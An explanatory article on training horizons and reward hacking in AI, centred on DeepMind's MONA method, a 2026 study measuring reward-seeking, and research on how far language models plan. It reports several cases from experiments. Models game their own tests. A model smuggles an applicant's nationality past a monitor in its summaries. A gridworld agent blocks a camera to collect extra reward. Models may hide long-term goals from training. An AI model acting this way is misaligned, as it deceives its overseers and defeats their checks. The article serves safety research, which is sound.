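Developers who want a model to pursue a goal such as next year's profit can't wait a year after every attempt, but they can reward short pieces of work according to how much they seem likely to add to that profit. If this works, the model acquires a goal that extends beyond the episode, as the developers intended. Carlsmith worries that it might be the wrong goal, because evaluators can't distinguish between possible goals as well from a forecast as from the outcome. For example, they might correctly expect a plan to make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to everyone else. Overall, Carlsmith judges that training models to pursue long-term goals, by either method, makes them more likely to acquire the kind of goal that motivates deception.

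### The dispute over scoring single actions

Myopic training has a deeper problem when rewards are based on forecasts, an argument *Non-myopia stories* credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose a model adds features to a program, and at the end of each episode a programmer scores the new feature by predicting how many users it will attract. A model that learns to predict future users and picks features accordingly will score well. Although every reward arrives within the episode, the model has learned to choose actions for their effects months later.

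The point can be made exact. Let M(s, a) be the approval an overseer gives to action a in state s. For any such approval function, there is a reward function that makes an agent with a long horizon choose the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × [the highest M(s′, a′) over actions a′]

Suppose γ = 0.9, the overseer gives 8 points to sending an email, and the best action in the situation that follows would get 10. The matching reward for the email is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. An agent that adds up discounted rewards values the email at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the same as the overseer's score. The two agents may still think differently, but we can't tell how either one thinks from the labels "myopic" and "long-horizon" alone.

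Critics of myopic training add that it requires a lot of knowledge from the overseer. A developer can train a Go program on results by knowing only who won, but training it one move at a time requires knowing how good each move is, which would have taken much more knowledge of Go than anyone had. The overseer could instead wait to see how an action turns out before scoring it, but then if the agent's first ten actions mislead the overseer about the eleventh, the overseer will approve all ten and the agent will learn the whole manipulation.

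Defenders reply that mistakes in reward functions and mistakes in approval scores have different consequences. An agent that maximises a long sum of rewards will steer towards any state that a flawed reward function overvalues, however far away it is, whereas a flawed approval score makes only one action look too good. A racing-game agent once learned to drive its boat in circles to collect points, and a person approving each move would presumably have stopped it. An agent could seize power through approved actions only if a long series of mistaken approvals happened to fit together.

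The critics answer that those mistakes aren't independent, because the same overseer makes all of them using the same faulty forecasts. They also doubt that an overseer can be skilled enough to train a capable agent and still be safe from manipulation. To approve the right bolts for a rocket months before launch, the overseer has to foresee the agent's later work in detail. Any propaganda in that work could then sway the overseer, just as it could sway the one who read the novel.

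The defence is strongest when the overseer, perhaps helped by other AI systems, is more capable than the agent and can reject a plan that gains power even if the plan would succeed. It weakens as the agent overtakes the overseer. The two sides nearly agree on what the agent ends up wanting. Several defenders accept that myopic training isn't especially likely to produce short-sighted thinking, and value it because it makes the overseer's errors less harmful.

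### Models that want reward

If a model has learned to pursue reward as an end in itself, its horizon depends on which rewards it treats as its own. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) distinguishes a model that pursues reward for the present episode from one that pursues reward for every copy of itself, now and later. The second would have much the same reasons to deceive as any other agent with long-term goals.

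What a model learns before reinforcement learning may favour the broader goal. The text that language models learn from usually describes an AI as one character with one name, and developers often train a consistent personality across all conversations. A model might therefore think of itself as everything that runs on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Reinforcement learning works against goals that extend beyond the current episode only if episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats, and a separate episode then rewards it for an honest account of what it did. A model whose only goal is the current reward confesses, while one whose goal is for later copies to be able to use the same trick may stay quiet and lose the reward, so training works against the broader goal. In isolated episodes, the two models behave identically. Isolating episodes is usually sensible because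 it removes the reward for investing in later ones, but it also keeps training from detecting and weakening a goal that extends beyond the current episode.

Even when episodes interact, a model could hide the broader goal to protect it from training. The post's tentative estimates for reward-seeking models in the near future are 55% for wanting reward on the present episode, 25% for a broader goal that the model protects, and 20% for a broader goal that it doesn't protect. These estimates are one informed judgement, and the post predicts that the balance will depend on how much training episodes interact.

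"The present episode" can also last longer than the phrase suggests. In its work on fitness-seekers (models that want whatever makes training preserve or reinforce their behaviour), Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode can therefore span several conversations or only part of one. If a model regards its whole deployment as one episode, it has a long time in which a takeover could raise its reward.

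#### Rewards that arrive years later

With few resources, an agent that gained control of its rewards could reward its own earlier actions, and an outside person or AI that gained power could reward a model that had helped. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers whether a model might act today in the hope of such a reward, even though nobody had contacted it. Whoever was in control could assign a high reward to a stored record of the action, or reward the helpful choice in simulations of the original situation.

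A cutoff counted in steps doesn't stop an agent from caring about events years away. An agent with T = 1 counts only the reward for its present action, but the formula doesn't specify when someone enters that reward. A correction made ten years later still matters to an agent that cares about the final figure, though not to one that cares only about the next hour. Redwood Research thinks that many fitness-seekers would have short horizons in calendar time, because their success in training always came from fairly quick results. It considers it plausible, but quite uncertain, that they would respond to distant incentives.

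Developers could make it harder for anyone to reward a model's action later by deleting the records needed to do so, at least for models that monitor other models. They could also try to teach a model to respond only to the developers' incentives. In one proposal, several copies of a model train in situations that look identical but have reward functions written by different people, and the developers deploy only the copy that trained on theirs.

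A short horizon might also not last through deployment. A model that wants reward may be deployed where there is no reward to seek, and nobody knows what goals it would then adopt. If one copy adopts a long-term goal, it has a reason to spread that goal through shared notes or memory, while a copy that cares only about its present score has little reason to preserve its short-term focus. Long-term goals are therefore more likely to spread than short-term ones, even if they seldom arise.

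### What the 2026 measurements show

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, measured how strongly a model's behaviour follows what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work. The study changed those beliefs by training the model further on invented articles and textbooks, since a model may distrust a claim that only appears in its instructions.

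The researchers made two copies of a model. One learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Setting the grader against another authority matters, because a model that heard only about the grader might assume that everyone wanted list comprehensions. The measure is

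grader gap = rate in the copy whose grader wants the feature − rate in the copy whose grader wants the opposite

If the first copy used list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

They applied this to snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across three features of coding style, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when they instead set users, the leadership and an invented EU law against one another. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive specifically to graders rather than to authority in general.

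The same thing happened in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. In the other, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. In both, the late snapshot's honesty depended much more than the early snapshot's on what the model thought the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. The gap for Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly, changed far less. When they trained models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, the measure identified the right one on a set of short programming tasks.

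These results are good evidence that training can make a model care about its grader, but they don't establish how far ahead the model plans. The researchers' definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to protect some other aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same group, describes the second case as pleasing oversight now to accomplish something else later. Either model would write list comprehensions for a grader that rewarded them, so either could produce an 86-point gap.

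Redwood Research discusses an "honest test" that comes closer to measuring the horizon. Developers truthfully offer the model control of its own reward in an isolated environment, and the model can work out that misbehaving may keep it from being deployed. A model that wants only its present reward should still give itself the maximum reward, while one that wants influence later should decline. But a well-behaved model should also decline, and a short-sighted one might if it suspects a trick. If developers then train against the models that accept, they may get a model that no longer believes such offers, or one that cares enough about being deployed to decline them.

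## Short-sighted optimisation with a far-sighted reward

People who defended scoring single actions had offered arguments but few experiments. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it on language models and in a small simulated world. MONA reinforces each action only for the reward it earns at that step, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

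MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In a *single-step* hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating. In a *multi-step* hack, an undesired strategy earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. An example is the worker who spent ten unpaid steps tampering with an output counter.

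MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues expect these to be easier to catch, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten. The agent also can't use early steps to reach a situation that no human understands.

### Reward plus approval

An agent trained with MONA chooses

action = argmax over a of [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ]

where r_I is the immediate reward from the environment and r_A is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. This is the greedy agent with T = 1. Any foresight it has comes from the overseer.

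We can try this on the worker from the earlier example, with 20 steps left and no machine. Suppose the overseer's approval for an action is the total reward that a worker who never tampers could earn afterwards.

| Action now | Reward now | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start building the machine | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Do ordinary work | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Start tampering with the counter | 0 | 32 | 32 |

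The worker starts the machine. Tampering would bring 50 over the whole run, but the overseer can discourage it without recognising it as tampering. A partly altered counter is no use to an honest worker, so the overseer sees the first step of tampering as wasted.

This makes the agent choose the action with the highest estimated value, using the approval as the estimate, so it would act optimally over the whole run if the estimate were exact. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert from every state, whereas a perfect imitator could only match the expert. The agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's own choice is one of its options.

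The idea comes from *approval-directed agents*, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after long consideration, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. He expected mistakes to do less harm in this design than in an agent with a goal. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error. The drawback is that the agent takes a good action only if it looks good to the overseer.

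The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if it drives across, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives a rating of 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the agent crosses, because crossing is very probably the best action. To prevent this, the overseer has to rate a fatal crossing far below a cautious detour.

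### What the agent has a reason to control

The safety argument for MONA depends on a theorem about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. For a single decision, it has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising.

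An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward over the whole episode, so it has a control incentive on every state and every reward from the present step to the end. An agent trained with MONA has a control incentive only on the present step's state, immediate reward and approval. Its action still affects later states, but it gains nothing by steering them because it does not maximise any later reward.

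The agent has a reason to control the approval itself. It could gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The proof also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. If the overseer waited to see what happened before giving a score, there would be such an arrow, and the agent would have a reason to influence whatever the overseer would look at.

Letting an overseer wait briefly before judging an action may be worth the risk. In the discussion of a post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the researchers recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. The researcher thought this would prevent many silly errors and seemed safe.

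The theorem covers only what training rewards, so, as with any myopic training, the network could still end up with a longer-term goal.

### Writing tests, then code

The first experiment imitates a case where developers can't fully check an agent's work and rely on the agent for part of the checking. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a programming problem in plain English. In the first step, it writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness but isn't told to consider how much of the problem they cover. In the second step, the model writes the program. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for long code.

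Farquhar and colleagues gave both training methods the same rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests the model had written beforehand, while in MONA it reinforced only the program. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave it something to learn.

The experiment used ten random seeds for each method, which vary chance details such as the order of the problems. Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, its programs tended to return a fixed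 value whatever the input. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests.

The reason MONA worked here is less clear than the result. Removing the benefit of weak tests doesn't by itself give the model a reason to write good ones, since a trivial test can be correct. David Lindner, one of the researchers, discussed this with Filan in *43*, a 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Lindner suspected that the scoring model slightly favoured thorough tests without being told to, and said the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone.

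Lindner considers this realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd. The method then needs an overseer who scores the first step of a hack slightly lower than honest work, even without knowing what the step is for. This is a much weaker requirement than detecting the hack.

### Deciding on loans

In the second experiment, the model has an incentive to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The model first summarises a fictional loan application, then accepts or rejects the application based on the summary alone. The monitor, again an ordinary copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, lowers the reward for the summary if it mentions or hints at the applicant's nationality.

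Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that a model could increase its reward by using nationality. Comparing the applicant's income with their expenses gave the "right" answer 70% of the time, while nationality gave it 100% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. A model that used only income and expenses would therefore average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and could do better only by using nationality.

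In all five seeds, ordinary training raised the model's score well above 0.4, yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. To find out whether nationality was responsible, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, and the model's score fell sharply. Its summaries had been passing on the applicant's nationality in a form that the monitor didn't detect. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score, because the reward for the decision had never reinforced anything in the summary.

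The researchers also tested whether this was really a multi-step hack by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the trained model, so the first trick needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

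In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the model earned *more* for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it covertly. They think it had a strong tendency to avoid the subject before the experiment, and that this shaped which strategies it tried. A model might therefore still conceal its reasoning even if developers stopped penalising it for what it wrote.

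Lindner was less sure why MONA had succeeded so completely. The second step still gets more reward if it uses any trace of nationality that ends up in the summary by chance. Lindner told Filan that the training may have been too weak to find such traces, and that stronger training might change the result. A fact with only two possible values is also easier to leak by accident than a more complicated one.

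These two experiments also show how MONA differs from *process supervision*, in which developers reward a model for individual steps of its work. Process supervision often trains the model on the sum of those rewards. Ordinary training in these experiments also used step-by-step rewards, and it still produced multi-step hacks.

Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step strategy that would earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues left one example out of their main results, an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes.

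### A camera, two boxes and a hole

The language-model experiments have only two steps per episode, so they can't show what happens as the horizon grows. The third experiment varies the horizon directly. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes. One corner has a hole, and a camera at the other end of the row points at it. The episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the reward is 1 for every box. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the box blocks the view of the hole, and the agent can push in both.

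Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, to encourage the agent to be quick, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The penalties therefore total at most 0.5, while pushing in a second box adds 1 to the reward. An agent that plans over the whole episode will block the camera whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

Farquhar and colleagues used backward induction to compute the agent's behaviour for every horizon from 1 to 50. For the approval, they used the value of each situation under a policy that pushes in one box as quickly as possible. Blocking the camera brings that policy no closer to finishing, so it earns no extra approval.

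With this perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at T = 1. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where the hack took few steps, and eventually from nearly everywhere. The agent switched once the horizon was long enough to include both the preparation and the second box, and the worker switched to tampering for the same reason.

#### What noise does to the safe range

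An overseer who already knows the best policy has little need for an agent to find it, so one experiment imitated a less reliable overseer by adding random errors to the approval scores. With these errors, the agent often failed to get any box into the hole at short horizons, pushed in one box at medium horizons, and blocked the camera at long ones.

Lindner told Filan that with noisy approval, a horizon of "something like five to 15" steps gave the intended behaviour. This range is rough and comes from one small grid, but it is wide enough that the designers didn't need to choose an exact horizon.

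More noise raises the lower end of this range, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for the overseer's mistakes. The upper end hardly moves, because it depends on how many steps the hack takes, so the safe range shrinks. Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered, but called it a fairly harmless kind of error. Random mistakes seldom make every step of a long hack look good. An overseer with a consistent bias towards the early steps of some hack would be more dangerous, and the experiment didn't include one.

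With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to get even one box into the hole, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. Presumably the noise sometimes gave a high score to a move that happened to block the camera.

Changing the environment shifted the range as we would expect. On larger grids, both the intended behaviour and the hack took more steps, so both needed a longer horizon. In another version, the agent had four partly transparent boxes and needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started hacking. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its easiest hack took, so they would have to use a low estimate.

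All of these agents planned by exact calculation. The team repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, running ten trials of each method. Agents trained with MONA put one box in the hole, while agents trained the ordinary way blocked the camera. The team then applied MONA to a network that already blocked the camera every time, and it stopped doing so. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from learning one.

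### Counting more than one reward

Farquhar and colleagues call the version with an adjustable horizon *M-step myopia*. In the terms used so far, the agent maximises the expected value of

r_I(1) + γ r_I(2) + … + γ^(T − 1) r_I(T) + r_A

where r_A is now the overseer's approval at the end of the window. Raising T shifts the source of foresight from the overseer to the agent's own optimisation. When T covers the whole episode, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

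M and T don't always match. The paper's formula sums M + 1 immediate rewards, so M = T − 1. In the gridworld experiments, M = 1 means that the agent counts one reward, so M = T.

When T is 2 or more, rewards beyond the current window can still affect what the agent does now, because each later step has its own window.

Suppose an agent counts only the current reward and the next one, and ordinary work earns 1 per step. At step 1, it can instead buy tools, which earns nothing at that step but raises the step 2 reward for tampering with a sensor from 0 to 1.5. Tampering at step 2 also brings a reward of 10 at step 3. Without that later reward, the agent would work at step 1, because working at both steps earns 2, while buying the tools earns at most 1.5 over the same two steps.

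With the prize, the agent will tamper at step 2 whether or not it has the tools, because step 3 is within its window by then. If training has taught the agent to expect this at step 1, working is worth 1 + 0 = 1 and buying the tools is worth 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, so it buys the tools. The 10 points are outside its window at step 1, but they affect which action is worth more then because they determine what the agent will do at step 2.

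The leak depends on the agent correctly anticipating its later choices, as the sophisticated agent did when it declined to buy a gym membership. A naive agent would work at step 1 and only start tampering at step 2. The gridworld planner is naive in this sense. A neural network trained on what actually happens in its episodes is closer to the sophisticated agent.

Farquhar and colleagues say the effect is hard to predict, though they expect it to be milder than optimising for the later rewards directly. It disappears at T = 1, where the only reward that counts arrives before any later choice. (A hack longer than the window also remains possible if its early steps happen to pay, as described earlier.)

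### Where the approval comes from

The approval has to come from the overseer's expectations. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in which they gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that was no longer learning, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it could still gain by influencing the copy. It learned to do so, and nationality affected the decisions again.

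They list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Misses good actions whose use the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecast may include the reward from a hack without mentioning the hack |
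| Finishes the task in a simulator, or for real, and scores the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Any hack that works in the simulator can return |
| Lets the agent finish for real and scores the result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.

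A prediction market is in the middle of the list because it can predict a reward accurately without showing the overseer why the reward will be high. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary gave away the applicant's nationality and correctly bet that the decision would earn a high reward. They would have no reason to explain their bets, so the overseer would approve the summary and unknowingly reinforce a hack.

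The general danger Filan described is an overseer who can foresee that a plan will succeed but not how. An overseer who can't foresee the success won't approve the plan's odd first steps, and one who can also foresee the method will reject the plan if the method is bad. Suppose an agent sets up a second program and tells it to maximise profit. The overseer may approve this because it correctly predicts that the program will make money, without being able to tell that it will do so by fraud.

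Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely with a person who imagines the plan step by step, because someone who can predict the result that well usually has some idea of how it comes about. That seems reasonable for plans made of familiar steps, but less convincing when the agent delegates the work to a program, a company or another person, since people often judge those by their results without knowing their methods. Richard Ngo's objection that approval can itself teach an agent to plan for distant effects applies here too.

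#### Learned approval

In practice, a developer would probably train a model to give the approval, since people can't score every action. Heath (2026) tried this in the gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

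| Training | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the DeepMind team released, so they confirm what the original runs contained but are not an independent replication. The last row comes from an agent Heath trained himself, which never hacked but failed to do its job about 88% of the time.

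Heath warns that an agent that succeeds at almost nothing has little opportunity to hack. The runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring back the hack.

Another limitation of the design is that someone must recognise the hack in advance to label the examples of hacking that train the second classifier. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to do this. A better test would train the approval model only on people's judgements of which actions seemed useful, and then check whether the agent found a hack that none of them had thought of.

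### Hacks within a step

In the coding experiment, the model sometimes cheated in a way that needed no preparation. It wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected output, without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising long programs, which works only because listing special cases makes a program longer. MONA did nothing to prevent this hack, because all of it took place in the second step.

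The length of a step therefore matters as much as the number of rewards the agent counts. In the interview with Filan, Lindner advised developers to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or start a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, they might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach made sense, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Longer steps give the agent more room both to find good solutions and to mislead the overseer. For a very capable system, the longest safe step might be too short to be useful.

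Lindner also remarked that ordinary training from human feedback is already close to MONA when it optimises a chatbot's replies one at a time. Such training gives the chatbot no reason to set up a later conversation to its advantage, though it does give it a reason to flatter the user now.

### The price of being understood

An overseer can't approve an action for advantages the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, and only recognised how good it was after the game. A program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play that move, because people would have had to see its value in advance.

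Filan doubted that the move was such a good example. Lee thought about it for a long time, and the commentators found it strange but didn't call it a mistake. A panel of strong players might well have approved it after studying it. Go programs have discovered other moves that would have been harder to approve, such as opening moves that look bad until one has played out the next ten. Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program with MONA, using a good amateur's judgement as the approval, and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it becomes.

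Lindner was optimistic that MONA could produce systems well beyond human ability, because it is usually easier to judge an idea than to have it. Researchers often recognise a student's proposal as excellent even though they wouldn't have thought of it. The theorem about experts supports this optimism to some extent, since it shows that the agent can improve on the expert's policy, though not by how much.

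How much of a drawback any of this is depends on how good the reward is. In Go, designers want the system to win and reward it for winning, so a winning move is good even if people can't understand it. In the coding experiment, the reward was flawed, and the model that received less reward wrote better programs.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually notice a hack and correct the reward. They recommended better monitoring first, and expected MONA to become necessary once developers could no longer count on detecting hacks or fixing them in time.

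They make an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the behaviour the monitor can't detect. In the loan experiment, a 2024 model had already learned to get its information past a monitor, so they advise against training over the full horizon with a monitor's score in the reward unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

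The MONA team built the tasks to make hacking easy to produce and easy to see, and did not regard the experiments as a test of how MONA would perform in a real product. They had tried more realistic tasks first, but at the time they had trouble getting even ordinary reinforcement learning to work on language models over many steps. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues said that this had probably become easier, but that most of the team had moved on to other work and hoped someone else would take it up.

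## How far ahead present language models look

The MONA team struggled to get multi-step training working on language models, but it has since become an active area of research. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 500 papers. Developers still use older methods with much shorter horizons too, so a single model usually goes through several kinds of training, each with its own horizon.

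### From the next word to the whole task

In the first stage of training, the model reads existing text and predicts each next token, which may be a word or part of one. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the token that follows. Its predictions don't change the rest of the text, so it has no later states to influence. The greedy choice is then also the best one in the long run, as it was for the website whose headlines didn't affect who visited next. This training can still reward preparation for later words, as Carlsmith observed.

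Some researchers find this too limiting for problems that need planning. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a model runs several steps ahead internally before it outputs a visible word, which improved its results on structured puzzles such as Sudoku.

In preference training, people or other models judge whole replies, and developers adjust the model to write replies that score well. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a decision problem with one step (T = 1). The episode starts with a prompt and ends with the model's reply, before the user's next message, so the objective is the expected reward for that reply. That single step can still contain many pages of reasoning, including any plan that starts and finishes within them.

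*Agentic* reinforcement learning has T > 1. The model acts, sees what happened and acts again, for example by searching the web, reading a page and running some code before it answers. It learns to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over the whole task. Developers may add small rewards for progress or score only the result. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gives one reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn, so a search on the first turn can get credit for a success many turns later.

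By 2026, some developers were lengthening the horizon instead of building bigger models. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained on long examples of search, engineering and scientific research. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* presents a search agent trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no examples from stronger commercial models.

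*Tev* (2026) trains language models with rewards for partial progress on long tasks. This raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score over five attempts from 0.17 to 0.28, compared with 0.33 for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5. A smaller model trained the same way also improved on medium-length tasks that the training data hadn't targeted.

Very long tasks remained hard for language models in July 2026. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the best model, Grok 4.5, completed 13 of 46 terminal tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed seven. These figures measure capability and don't show how far ahead a model's goals extend.

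### What training on whole tasks changes

We might expect a model trained on whole tasks to make more far-sighted choices at each step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in identical situations before and after such training.

One task was a grid puzzle small enough for the researchers to calculate the exact value of every move, accounting for everything that could follow in the remaining turns. The trained model did better than the original in only 42.8% of situations. The figure was 46.8% in a programming task, where the researchers scored each draft by the tests it passed. The trained model still completed more tasks overall.

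The trained model's advantage over the original appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next choice about two-thirds of the time. From those positions, it solved 51.3% of the grid puzzles, compared with 38.6% for the original.

The model is more likely to have learned to recover from errors than to accept worse moves now for a later benefit, because the value of each move in the grid puzzle already included later benefits. Recovering from errors helps only if there are turns left. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better. Varying the number of turns during training reduced this problem.

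In this experiment, the longer horizon made the model more persistent but did not improve its individual choices. That is a bad tradeoff if the task involves irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

### Step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy

A model can reason at length about each step and still pick whatever looks best at that moment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions whose answers lay several links away in a network of facts. The agent started at one entry and chose a link to follow at each step. Every network contained a path to the answer, so failures came from the agent's choices rather than missing information.

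They compared four ways of choosing:

- *Single step* follows the link with the highest immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps several partial paths but ranks them by the same immediate scores.
- *Lookahead* simulates a short way beyond each link before choosing.
- *FLARE*, their own method, simulates paths three steps long, has a language model compare them, and uses the results to revise the value of the first link. It then takes one step and plans again.

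| Method | Correct answers | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first column gives the average for four models and two agent designs on one of three sets of questions. A trap is a link that scores well immediately but leads somewhere worse. Most of the errors happened at the first step. When the researchers forced a correct first choice, all the strategies did about equally well. When they forced a trap, all of them failed. In one of the two designs, the small Llama 8B model with FLARE answered 73.9% of these questions correctly, while the much stronger GPT-4o, choosing one step at a time, answered 68.6%.

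Step-by-step reasoning looks greedy in this comparison partly because Wang and colleagues define it as choosing the action with the best immediate score. They prove that such a policy can miss any amount of later reward, as the agent with the two loops did. The proof doesn't show whether a particular model reasons this way, and the models they tested are now old.

Results in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls through text commands, suggest that training can replace much of the explicit search. An agent that reasoned step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE's explicit search raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% with only the partial lookahead in its own reasoning.

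#### Plans that models write but don't use

Reasoning models often write out possible futures before they act. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether those futures affect the decision. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares and analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. These models looked 1.78 moves ahead on average, counting each player's moves separately. Earlier research had estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead.

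The researchers then tried to predict each model's move from the positions it had considered. One of their formulas multiplied the influence of deeper positions by a factor γ. For every model they fitted, the best value of γ was close to zero, so the deeper positions had almost no influence.

Researchers tested which parts of the written reasoning affected three models' choices by deleting parts of it and letting each model choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only what the model had written about the move's immediate result reduced that share to below 5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well made hardly any further difference.

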